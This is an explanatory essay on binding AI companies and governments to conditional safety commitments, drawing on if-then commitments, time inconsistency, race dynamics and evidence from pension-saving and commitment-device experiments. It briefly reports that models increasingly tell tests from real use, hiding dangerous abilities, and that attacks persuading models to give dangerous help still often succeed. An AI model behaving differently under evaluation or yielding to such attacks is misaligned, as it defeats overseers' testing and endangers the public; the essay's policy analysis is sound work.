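# Binding AI Companies and Governments in Advance to Conditional Safety Measures

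## What a precommitment is, and why unseen risks make one hard to write

A precommitment is a decision made now that limits or directs what the same person or body can do later. An employee who agrees today to save part of next year's pay rise makes one, as does a parliament that passes a law raising the pension age in twenty years. In AI safety, precommitments are company promises or laws that require a developer to take a specified measure if a specified condition is met. They mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies and governments usually write them before anyone has seen the danger they address.

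The main reason to decide so early is that some safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model, take a long time to prepare. Developers have to prevent theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can remove its protections. They also have to stop users from persuading the model to give dangerous help, which remains an unsolved problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on such protections succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

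Evidence of danger may come late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Testing only partly solves this problem, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. By the time the evidence arrives, whoever has to act on it will probably have a finished, expensive model, waiting customers and a close rival.

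### The if-then commitment

The usual form of precommitment in AI is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes it as a commitment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or developing the model if it needs time to meet that requirement. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is not a neutral party, because he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it.

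Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and a model that could replace an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people who could. He therefore sets the trigger at a model that could coach a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The coaching must give that person a substantial chance (above 10 per cent, for instance) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer of such a model may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

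A trigger of this sort, defined by what a model can do, is a capability threshold. A complete commitment needs five more parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The observable condition that sets the commitment in motion | The model can coach a novice to a real chance of success |
| Test | How anyone finds out whether the condition holds | Trials with novices on a harmless stand-in task, or easier exams |
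| Measure | What must then happen | Misuse protections that hold, and secure storage of the weights |
| Deadline | By when | Before release or storage, with a safety margin |
| Enforcer | Who checks, and with what power | Company boards and outside auditors at first, regulators later |
| Escape clause | When the party may set the commitment aside | A developer outside the commitment is about to overtake |

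The test is the hardest part to write. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they produced and released a weapon, but nobody can run it. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were much easier, such as exam questions in biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them does little to show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the measure takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) adds that developers should work out the hardest test they could practically run. Once a model passes that test, the developer has no practical way left to show that the model is safe and should act as if it had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers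 did something similar in 2025, applying stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had reached a threshold.

A promise can be conditional and still lack most of these parts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that companies can build AI safely, and he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has a condition and a measure, but the condition is a belief held by the company's own leaders, and the promise includes no test or outside enforcer.

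One political attraction of the if-then form is that people who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same text as people who never expect them, because the sceptics think they will have to do little more than some testing. The if-then form suits only some problems, though. Karnofsky points out that where a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can put it in place as soon as the risk looks plausible. The form also works badly for harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single moment triggers the measure.

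### Time inconsistency

A party that makes a commitment can later repeal, suspend, weaken or ignore it. One cause is time inconsistency, in which the party prefers one plan in advance but a different action when the time comes, despite having learned nothing new.

In individuals the usual culprit is present bias, an extra weight on whatever happens now. A simple formula captures it:

value now = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

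Here u₀ is the gain or loss in the current period, u₁ is the gain or loss one period later, and so on. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks all later gains and losses.

Suppose a plan costs 8 in one period and brings 10 in the next, and β is 0.7. One period before the cost falls due, the person discounts both amounts, so the plan is worth 7 − 5.6 = +1.4 and the person signs up. When the cost falls due, the person discounts only the benefit, so the plan is worth 7 − 8 = −1 and the person backs out. With a benefit of 10, the same thing happens for any cost between 7 and 10.

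This reversal comes from giving the present special weight, not from ordinary impatience. Someone who is only impatient, and multiplies by 0.7 for every period of waiting, values the plan at 4.9 − 5.6 = −0.7 in advance and −1 on the day, and so never signs up. An immediate penalty slightly above 1 for backing out would keep the biased planner to the plan. An arrangement that penalizes or prevents backing out is called a commitment device. Another approach is to have people decide while the cost is still in the future, as the workplace pension plan Save More Tomorrow does.

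A company does not have a β in the way a person does, although managers facing a release date and quarterly results may act as if it did. Governments can run into time inconsistency without any bias. Kydland and Prescott made that case in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and the background paper to their 2004 Nobel Prize singles it out as the article's key insight. The problem arises because people anticipate what the government will do later. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates this with floods. A government wants to discourage people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will pay no flood relief. Once the houses have flooded, though, helping the owners is kinder and perhaps the better policy. People foresee this and build anyway. The government ends up paying relief for houses it never wanted built, even though its goals stayed the same and its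 intentions were good throughout.

The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. Suppose a law bars the release of models above some threshold unless certain safeguards exist. If developers expect the government to waive the rule once a valuable model is ready but the safeguards are not, they have less reason to build the safeguards in time.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that binds in advance. The St. Louis Fed divides such rules into those that require the same action whatever happens ("no flood relief, period") and those that fix in advance different responses to different circumstances. An if-then commitment is the second, flexible kind.

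### Two companies in a race

A company with no bias at all may still break a promise to be careful because of what its competitors do. This is a collective action problem: all would gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. Take two companies, A and B, with these payoffs (A's comes first):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

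A gains by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a petition for an international way to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury making the same argument about countries, that America cannot pause because China won't.

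If A promises to hold back whatever B does, B gets 3 by also holding back or 4 by racing, so B races. A then gets 0, which is less than it would have got without the promise. A does better by promising to hold back if B does and to race if B races. B then gets 3 by holding back or 1 by racing, so B holds back.

This works only if B believes A, who could still get 4 by racing once B has stopped. A commitment that others believe is usually called *credible*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, describes two broad ways to make a commitment credible. One is to attach penalties that make the promiser want to keep its word, and the other is to remove the option of breaking it.

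A also has to be able to see what B is doing. With the payoffs above, each month of undetected racing gives the cheat 1 more than restraint would, and each month of open racing afterwards lowers both companies' payoffs by 2, so cheating is more attractive the longer it stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the same result in a fuller model. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can keep new capabilities to themselves for a while before release, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

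*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the problem with a numerical example of two countries. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret restart would need to close the gap. After two years, it would need under six months. An agreement in this scenario holds until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so the dates mean little, but they show how much an agreement can depend on the cost of monitoring.

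A company can also offer checking without waiting for the others. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan that begins with outside evaluators working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to that step on its own, but the next step, common limits on the pace of progress, needs the whole industry.

In this game, the escape clause in an if-then commitment is half of a conditional promise. Karnofsky suggests that a developer might stop adhering to its commitment if someone outside it were close to building more capable models. This protects the developer from ending up with 0, but it gives the outsider a reason to hold back only if the outsider values the developer's restraint and can verify it. Under a stricter wording from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing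 the risk. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and help governments limit every developer, including itself.

The table leaves out the possibility that a disaster could ruin the winner too, which matters a good deal for AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, no lasting joint restraint is stable. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can be stable. If the hazard is high enough, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest alone can support restraint. So whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the technology is, which real companies, unlike the firms in the model, have to guess.

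### New information

That guess can change before the promise falls due, and breaking the promise may then be right. Return to the plan that costs 8, and suppose that the benefit of 10 arrives only if the danger is real. A planner with no present bias puts the chance of that at 90 per cent, so the plan is worth 9 − 8 = +1. If new evidence lowers the chance to 50 per cent, the plan is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and the planner should drop it. But an observer sees only that the planner broke the promise when it fell due, as someone with present bias would.

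New information changes a risk estimate more when nobody has observed the risk. A ministry that sets pension contributions decades ahead has long records of wages and deaths, so one more year of data seldom changes its estimates much. No such record exists for weapons built with the help of an AI model. Estimates of that risk rest on argument, analogy and some stand-in experiments, so the first direct evidence could move an estimate from 90 per cent to 50, or from 10 to 90.

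The people drafting the commitment may also have picked the wrong thing to measure. Some rules apply once training a model has taken a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, which these rules do not measure.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses this problem to defend having waited to support stricter laws. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 the form the dangers would take was so unclear that detailed laws would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required disclosure. He now wants tighter rules, including mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, because models have since proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws.

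Karnofsky had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in 2024. He argued that companies should commit on educated guesses and revise them, because thorough research on where to put the thresholds could take years, during which the dangers might become harder to prevent. A company risks little by promising strong security for model weights early, since that helps against many threats, including some that nobody has thought of yet. It risks more by promising a safeguard tailored to one imagined attack.

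The party with the most to gain from revising a commitment often also produces the evidence for the revision. Under many company policies, the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and pays for any measures they trigger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic itself came to see this as a fault in its earlier policy, because the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold reached when doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. Any company that wants to abandon a commitment, whether from present bias or fear of a rival, can say that it has learned something new, and sometimes that will be true. Outsiders can more easily tell whether it is true if the commitment states in advance what evidence would justify a change and has someone other than the company judge that evidence.

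## Save More Tomorrow: agreeing today to save more later

Retirement saving is one of the few areas where researchers can count how many people agree to a future sacrifice and how many follow through. Those who back out have rarely learned anything new about the need for a pension. Most of the evidence comes from the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account to which employees contribute part of their salary, often with a matching contribution from their employer.

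Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, two behavioural economists, designed Save More Tomorrow for employees who think they should save more but keep putting it off. Some time before the next pay rise, the employer asks them to commit part of their future rises to their pension. If they agree, their contribution rate goes up automatically when the rise comes, so the extra saving comes out of the rise. The rate goes up again with each later rise until it reaches a cap, and employees can leave the plan at any time.

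The delay deals with present bias, because employees decide before the cost falls due.

Delaying the increase in saving until a pay rise deals with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. An employee who earns $40,000 and saves 3.5 per cent of it has $38,600 left before tax. Raising the saving rate to 6.5 per cent immediately would cut that to $37,400. If the increase waits for a pay rise of 3.5 per cent, the employee has $38,709 left, slightly more than before. That amount may buy less than before because of inflation, but the figure on the payslip has not fallen.

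The automatic increases make use of inertia. People who mean to save more usually have to fill in a form, and many never do. Once they join the plan, they have to fill in a form only if they want to stop. The right to leave makes joining less risky. It also makes the plan a very soft commitment device, because backing out takes only a little effort, whereas some savings accounts charge a penalty or lock the money away.

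### The first trial

Thaler and Benartzi reported the first trial in 2004. Employees first heard a recommendation to raise their saving at once, and only those who turned it down could join the plan. Although this made them an unpromising group, 78 per cent joined, and 80 per cent of the joiners were still in the plan at their fourth pay rise. Over 40 months, the joiners' average saving rate went from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay, or roughly 2.5 points per pay rise.

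The offer was not assigned at random, so the trial cannot show how much of that increase the plan caused. Employees chose whether to join, and those who wanted to save more might have increased their saving somewhat without the plan. A randomized trial would have withheld the plan from a random selection of the employees who had refused the immediate increase, and then followed both groups. The results from one firm also may not apply to others.

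The trial also cannot show which feature of the plan raised saving, since everyone who joined got the delay, the link to pay rises and the automatic increases together. Two decades later, Freeman and Skimmyhorn (2025) wrote in *Save more tomorrow, today* that researchers still knew relatively little about this. They analysed a large randomized trial in which the US Department of Defense emailed service members who were due a pay rise for length of service and encouraged them to save more. Among people who had not been saving in the scheme, they found that emails with a deadline or salary information raised participation by about one percentage point, from 1.25 per cent in the control group, and contribution rates by about 0.05 points. This is only weak evidence against the first trial, because an email is a much weaker prompt than a standing agreement to save more at every rise, but it does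 suggest that good timing achieves little by itself.

### What employees do when they need not choose

Employees need to make only one decision under Save More Tomorrow. An employer can remove the need for even that decision by changing the default, the option that applies if an employee does nothing.

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) plan in April 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled all new recruits at 3 per cent of pay unless they refused. The employer's match, the choice of funds and the rules on withdrawals stayed the same.

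After 3 to 15 months in the job, 86 per cent of employees hired under the new rule were saving in the plan, compared with 37 per cent of those hired the year before at the same stage. Even after another year to sign up, only 49 per cent of the earlier group were saving. Automatic enrolment also narrowed the gap in participation between the highest and lowest pay bands from about 55 percentage points to 15.

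This was not a randomized trial either, but it is better evidence of cause and effect than the first trial of Save More Tomorrow. Which rule applied to recruits depended on their date of hire, not their own choice, and the two groups were fairly similar.

The default also led some people to save less. About three-quarters of the participants hired under the new rule stayed at 3 per cent, and the average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay. Much of that fall came from adding people who would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12 per cent of the new recruits were at 3 per cent when, under the old rule, they would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. Participation more than doubled, but saving across all employees (participation multiplied by the average rate) rose by only about two-fifths, from about 2.7 to 3.8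 per cent of pay.

Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to procrastination and partly to employees treating the default as advice from the company. If employees do treat it as advice, an employer that picks a low rate to avoid discouraging anyone also leads its staff to believe that a low rate is enough.

An employer cannot solve this just by setting a very high default. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a plan that started people at 12 per cent of income. A year after joining the firm, three quarters of employees had opted out of that rate. Automatic escalation seems to avoid this problem, because the rate can start low and climb. It uses the rising contributions of Save More Tomorrow but makes them the default, so employees get them without having agreed to them.

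### Why the long-run gains are smaller

Early results for escalation were very good. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported in 2013 that take-up rose from about 25 per cent to about 85 per cent when employers made escalation the default. American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to have automatic enrolment and escalation.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, looked at what these policies add in the long run. They used records from nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, default escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules covered only new recruits, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the changes with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person they built up a notional balance, as a fraction of salary, month by month:

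balance this month = 1.05^(1/12) × balance last month + c(1 + mv)/12

Here c is the share of salary the employee pays in, m is the employer's matching rate, and v is the share of the match the employee keeps after leaving. The 1.05 gives everyone the same return of 5 per cent a year, so that luck in the stock market does not affect the comparison. The researchers then subtracted the cash people withdraw when they leave a job and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the remaining balance. If someone with no employer match pays in 5 per cent throughout and withdraws 42 per cent of the balance on leaving, the equivalent constant rate is 5 × 0.58 = 2.9 per cent.

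On this measure, automatic enrolment alone raised saving by an average of 0.6 per cent of income at four firms. Adding default escalation to existing automatic enrolment raised it by 0.2 per cent of income at two firms. That figure was 0.3 in an earlier version of the paper, which NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024) summarizes. At three firms that introduced both policies together, saving rose by 0.8 per cent of income. The average increase across all nine firms was 0.6 per cent. Choi and colleagues would have estimated 2.6 per cent if they had projected forward from the first year of employment, assumed that 85 per cent of people accept escalation, and ignored withdrawals and lost employer contributions.

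One reason for the difference is that many people opt out of the increases. At the five firms with default escalation, only 40 per cent of the employees still there on the first escalation date let their rate go up. In a larger set of 21 plans, the share was 43 per cent on the first date, 36 on the second and 29 on the third.

The older figure of 85 per cent came from data that mostly ended before the first increase was due. It counted everyone who had not yet opted out, so for most plans it could not show how many people would accept the increase. That may not explain the whole difference, because in the one plan where Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler could see a first increase, only 9 per cent opted out. Acceptance also varies widely between employers, from 17 to 67 per cent at the five firms, and was about 60 per cent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suspect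 that the dates were more noticeable to employees in their sample. If so, some of the people who accept increases elsewhere have not noticed that their contributions are going up.

These employees had never asked for the increases, unlike the people in the first trial of Save More Tomorrow, 80 per cent of whom stayed in through four pay rises. Agreeing in person may make people more likely to stick to a plan, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the firms were different and the people in the first trial had chosen to join.

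Another reason is that people catch up on their own. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that about 25 per cent of employees hired before automatic enrolment were in the plan after one month, 55 per cent after two, and 80 per cent by the twentieth. At one of the nine firms that Choi and colleagues studied, the gap in contributions between recruits with and without automatic enrolment fell from 2.3 per cent of income at the opt-out deadline to 0.6 per cent by the end of the first year. They also found that most of the increases under escalation would have happened without it. Some of the rise from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent in the first trial might also have happened anyway, though it is hard to believe that all of it would have.

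Job changes also greatly reduce the gains from automatic escalation. In Vanguard's plans with automatic features, 29 per cent of new employees had left within a year and 52 per cent within three. Someone who leaves before the first escalation date never gets an increase, and someone who moves to another firm with escalation starts again at the initial contribution rate. Many employers also let staff keep matching contributions only after several years of service, so early leavers forfeit some or all of them.

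Employees who left the firms in the study withdrew 42 per cent of their balances in cash. At the time, if a former employee's account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it without asking them, and nearly all the money in accounts of that size left the pension system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the share of savings that left the system was 9 percentage points higher among the people it covered.

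Nine firms are a small sample, and the result for escalation depends heavily on how many people opt out. When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's higher acceptance rates, the gain from adding escalation rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of income, and the gain from introducing both policies together rose to 1.1 per cent. That is still less than a third of the 3.5 per cent that the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* gives for those firms under the optimistic assumptions. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the conclusion that first-year results overstate the long-run gain looks solid.

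Choi and colleagues suggest making savings from old jobs harder to cash in, carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next employer, or linking contribution increases to age. The last two would keep the commitment from resetting when a worker changes jobs.

### Support for measures that start later

Research outside pensions also supports the idea that people agree more readily to things that will happen in the future. Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, studied choices that people feel they should make but do not want to make, such as using less petrol. In four experiments on choices about donations, public policy and self-improvement, people were more likely to choose what they thought they should when the choice would take effect in the distant future.

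In one of the experiments, participants said how strongly they would support or oppose various programmes, including a policy on petrol prices. Half learned that the programmes would start as soon as possible, and half that they would start in the distant future, for instance in two years. Support was higher in the second group. This seems to be partly because people think about distant events more abstractly, and so give more weight to the principle than to the inconvenience.

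This is encouraging for anyone trying to pass an unpopular law with a late starting date. But the participants only stated their support and did not then have to pay more for petrol, so the experiments don't show whether people who back a measure two years ahead still back it when it takes effect. Conner's *Help People Do the Right Thing* mentions a finding by Anna Breman that involved real money. Regular donors to a charity increased their donations by more when the charity asked them to start the increase later.

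Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *Beware Commitment*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks that people express ideals about the distant future partly because it is easy, and that they avoid binding contracts because they do not really want to live by those ideals. On this view, people's support for a distant measure predicts little about what they will accept when it takes effect. The people who opted out of escalation fit this view to some extent, but those who stayed in Save More Tomorrow do not.

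### When a promise for later replaces action now

People who would have acted at once may also choose the later date if offered it. Beshears, Dai, Milkman and Benartzi observed this in a field experiment at four American universities. *Save More Today or Tomorrow* (Reiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which all four co-wrote, gives the fullest account.

In October 2013 the universities' pension administrator sent 5,196 employees a postcard that they could return to start saving, or in some cases to save more. The preset rate was 3 per cent of pay at three universities and 5 per cent at the fourth. Half the employees, chosen at random, could only sign up to start immediately. The other half could choose to start immediately or at a stated time two to six months later.

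The researchers had hoped the second card would increase saving. In a survey by Reiff and colleagues, 74 per cent of industry professionals and 62 per cent of marketing professors also predicted that offering both options would lead people to save more.

Instead, the share of employees who raised their saving at once was 1.9 percentage points lower with the second card, or about a quarter lower. By the following June, the share who had raised their saving did not differ significantly. The later option had brought in no detectable group of new savers, and some people who would have started in November had put it off. Average saving in the plan over the eight months was lower by 0.14 per cent of pay, or about a sixth. The evidence for this drop in average saving is fairly weak (p = 0.046), but the drop in immediate sign-ups is much clearer.

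Reiff and colleagues think that employees read the card as a hint about how urgent saving is. An employer that offers "now" and "later" side by side seems to consider either acceptable, while one that asks for "now" and mentions "later" only to those who refuse seems to consider saving urgent. Because the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the result, they tested it in two preregistered online experiments. In one, participants imagined a new job and chose among three benefits, including a pension and life insurance. In the other, they could sign up for an assessment of their finances.

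| | Now only | Now or later, side by side | Now first, later if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| University employees who raised their saving at once | 7.5% | 5.9% | not tested |
| University employees who had raised it by June | 12.3% | 11.6% | not tested |
| Benefits chosen at once, out of three | 1.86 | 1.49 | 1.93 |
| Benefits chosen in total | 1.86 | 1.84 | 2.14 |
| Signed up for an immediate assessment | 32.0% | 28.2% | 33.1% |
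| Signed up for an assessment at any time | 32.0% | 48.0% | 57.4% |

Both online experiments got the best results by asking people to act immediately and offering a delay only to those who refused. The first trial of Save More Tomorrow did the same. The plan was open only to people who had already refused to save more right away, so it could displace little immediate saving.

The side-by-side offer did help with the assessment, raising total sign-ups from 32 to 48 per cent, though slightly fewer people signed up immediately. The choice of date may also matter. *Using fresh starts to nudge increased retirement savings* (Beshears, Dai and colleagues, 2021) reports a companion experiment with 6,082 university employees. Some mailings tied the later start to a date that feels like a new beginning, such as a birthday or the first day of spring. More people signed up, and they saved more, than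 when the mailing offered an equally distant date without such a label.

Whether a later option helps overall depends on how many people it brings in, how many it diverts, and how long the delay is compared with the period that matters. Suppose it brings in r new savers, leads d others to wait, and delays the start by L months out of a total of T. If everyone saves the same amount each month, total saving goes up only if

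r(T − L) > dL

Over eight months, with a four-month delay, the option to start later increases total saving only if it brings in more people than it diverts from starting now, which it did not do at the universities. Over 30 years, one new saver would outweigh nearly 90 people who each start four months late. For a pension, then, a short delay matters little if it gets more people to join.

The formula weights every month equally, which is a reasonable approximation for pension contributions but a poor one for safeguards on a dangerous AI model. If a developer promises better protection for its next model when it could add some to the current one, the current model stays exposed in the meantime. Later safeguards can't undo a catastrophe that happens in that gap. A lawmaker who accepts the promise may also stop pressing for protection that is available now.

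The people in these experiments were making choices about pensions and similar things, so we can only guess whether an AI company would take a distant deadline as a sign that the regulator is in no hurry. But putting the requests in the right order takes a regulator little effort. It can first ask for the safeguards a developer can adopt now, and accept a promise to act by a set date only for those the developer cannot yet build or has refused to adopt at once.

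## Locked savings accounts and forfeitable deposits

Employees can easily leave Save More Tomorrow or refuse an automatic increase, but other commitment devices penalize people for backing out. In *Commitment Devices*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) call a commitment hard if breaking it carries a real penalty, such as lost money, and soft if the only consequence is psychological, such as feeling that one has let oneself down.

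Soft commitments can work, according to a study of university students. *Soft Commitments, Reminders and Academic Performance* (Himmler, Jäckle and Weinschenk, 2017) reports that inviting students to sign a non-binding agreement to stay on track for graduation improved their progress through exams, while reminders alone had no effect. The argument for a hard device is that people may break a promise that carries no penalty as soon as keeping it becomes unpleasant. Three field experiments with rural banks on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered people hard devices and recorded who accepted and what happened to them.

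### A locked savings account

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, designed an account that clients could pay into but not withdraw from until they reached a goal. Each client chose the goal, which was either a date, such as the month when school fees fell due, or an amount. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. An escape clause for emergencies required a hospital bill, a death certificate or official proof that the client had moved away, and nobody used it in the first six months.

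The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of the bank and randomly divided them into three groups. One group received a visit and an offer of the account, another received a similar visit that only encouraged them to save, and a third received no visit. Of the 710 people who got the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group with no visit. The difference was about 81 per cent of average savings before the offer. The average includes everyone who turned the account down, so the gain per account was larger, at roughly 1,700 pesos. The money does not seem to have come from clients' other accounts at the bank, though it may have come from cash at home or from other banks.

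The estimate of 411 pesos is imprecise (significant at the 10 per cent level but not at 5). The difference from the group that received only encouragement was smaller, 288 pesos, and not statistically significant. Ashraf and colleagues got a clearer result when they counted how many clients raised their savings by over a fifth, a measure that a few large savers can't dominate. Clients offered the account were 6.4 percentage points more likely to do so than those who received only encouragement. So the account itself probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

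Half of the 202 clients who opened an account made no deposits after the first. Of the 62 who chose an amount as their goal, six reached it within the year. The account blocked withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and only two clients set up automatic transfers.

### A deposit against smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher contract. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them an account. A smoker who accepted paid in at least 50 pesos (about $1), could add more for six months, and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to anyone who passed and gave all of it to charity if the smoker failed or missed the test.

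Only 83 people (11 per cent) signed. Most offers included a weekly visit from a collector, and only 4 per cent of the smokers who would have had to go to the bank instead signed. By the end, the average account held about 550 pesos, roughly what its owner would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

About two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test and lost their deposits, which averaged 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 pesos for those who passed. This doesn't show that a bigger deposit makes people quit, because smokers chose how much to pay in, and those who were managing to quit had more reason to keep paying.

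The test at six months was also fairly easy to cheat, because the bank arranged it up to four weeks ahead and a few days without cigarettes could be enough to pass. Giné and colleagues therefore put more weight on a second test at twelve months, which was held with only a day or two of notice and no deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including the large majority who refused it, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Few smokers quit without help, so this is an increase of more than a third.

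The contract's effect thus continued after the contract ended, but not for everyone. Of the 29 people who passed at six months, 15 failed at twelve. One woman who worked in a bar told an interviewer that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist cigarettes, and that she lost this incentive when the programme ended. She was smoking again soon after the first year. Two other successful clients thought they would have quit eventually anyway.

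### Penalties that were too small

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, let people choose their own penalty. The study started with 913 people, nearly all women who managed a household budget. Bank staff helped them write a savings plan for a large expense and offered them a free ordinary account. Half, chosen at random, could then make the plan binding by agreeing to pay in a fixed sum every week or two for three to six months. If they fell three payments behind, the bank would close the account and donate their chosen penalty to charity. The minimum penalty was 150 or 250 pesos, depending on the size of the savings goal. The bank instead offered a quarter of the sample a locked account like the one in the earlier trial, and made no further offer to the last quarter.

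By their goal date, people offered the binding plan had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, compared with 148 pesos more for people offered the locked account. But of the 114 who signed up for the binding plan, 63 (55 per cent) defaulted, and for most of them the penalty was about a day's wage or more. Thirty-one of the defaulters lost everything they had paid in. Four in five clients had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

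Bad luck explains only some of the defaults. Thirty-five of the defaulters, nearly a third of everyone who signed up, stopped right after their opening deposit. Households reported emergencies such as illness or a lost job at a rate of under 3 per cent a week. The bank had already closed 41 of the 63 accounts when a tropical storm hit the region.

John argues that many clients knew they had a problem with saving but underestimated it. The plan from the first section, which costs 8 on the day and brings 10 later, shows how underestimating the problem leads to a loss. Someone with a β of 0.7 needs a penalty above 1 to keep to the plan, but the penalty they choose in advance depends on what they believe their β will be.

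| Believed β | Expected value of going ahead, on the day | Penalty chosen | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | −1 | 1.1 | Keeps to the plan |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.6 | Backs out and pays 0.6 |
| 0.9 | +1 | None | Backs out and pays nothing |

The person who believes the value is 0.75 ends up worst off. Someone more deluded sees no need for a contract, so they lose no money on one. In this simple model, a penalty slightly too small to change behavior is worse than no penalty, because the person still loses money.

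People who know that their bias is severe may also stay away, for a different reason. Someone with a β of 0.2 needs a penalty above 6. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that illness or a lost job will make saving impossible. The expected gain from the plan is then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, but the expected penalty is at least 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so it is sensible to refuse. (Both amounts lie in the future when the person signs, so β shrinks them equally.)

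John's data loosely fit this account. People who showed present bias when choosing between money now and money later were more likely to sign up and then default if they said they felt little temptation. Those who reported strong temptation more often declined, and chose higher penalties if they did sign. But only 22 per cent of defaulters showed present bias on this measure. The measure probably misses many cases, as John suggests, but other factors also mattered. Clients with less say over household money defaulted more often, perhaps because regular saving led to arguments at home. Some clients may also have taken the minimum penalty as the bank's recommendation, much as employees in Madrian and Shea's study seem to have taken the default contribution rate.

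Many defaulters learned from the experience. When the bank offered a second round, 71 per cent of them declined, compared with 35 per cent of those who had completed their plans.

### Why few people want a strict device

Laibson (2015) points out in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that very few binding commitment contracts exist except where behavioural economists or their students have set them up. Shops and banks ought to find plenty of customers for such contracts if present bias is common and people are at least partly aware of it. His main explanation for the shortage is that a strict commitment removes flexibility, which is valuable when the future is uncertain.

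In his example, a person has to do a task that takes about an hour. The effort it costs depends on how busy the day is. It is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and the person finds out only on the day. Every day of delay costs another $5. If the person does the task on the first day when the effort costs no more than c, the expected total cost is

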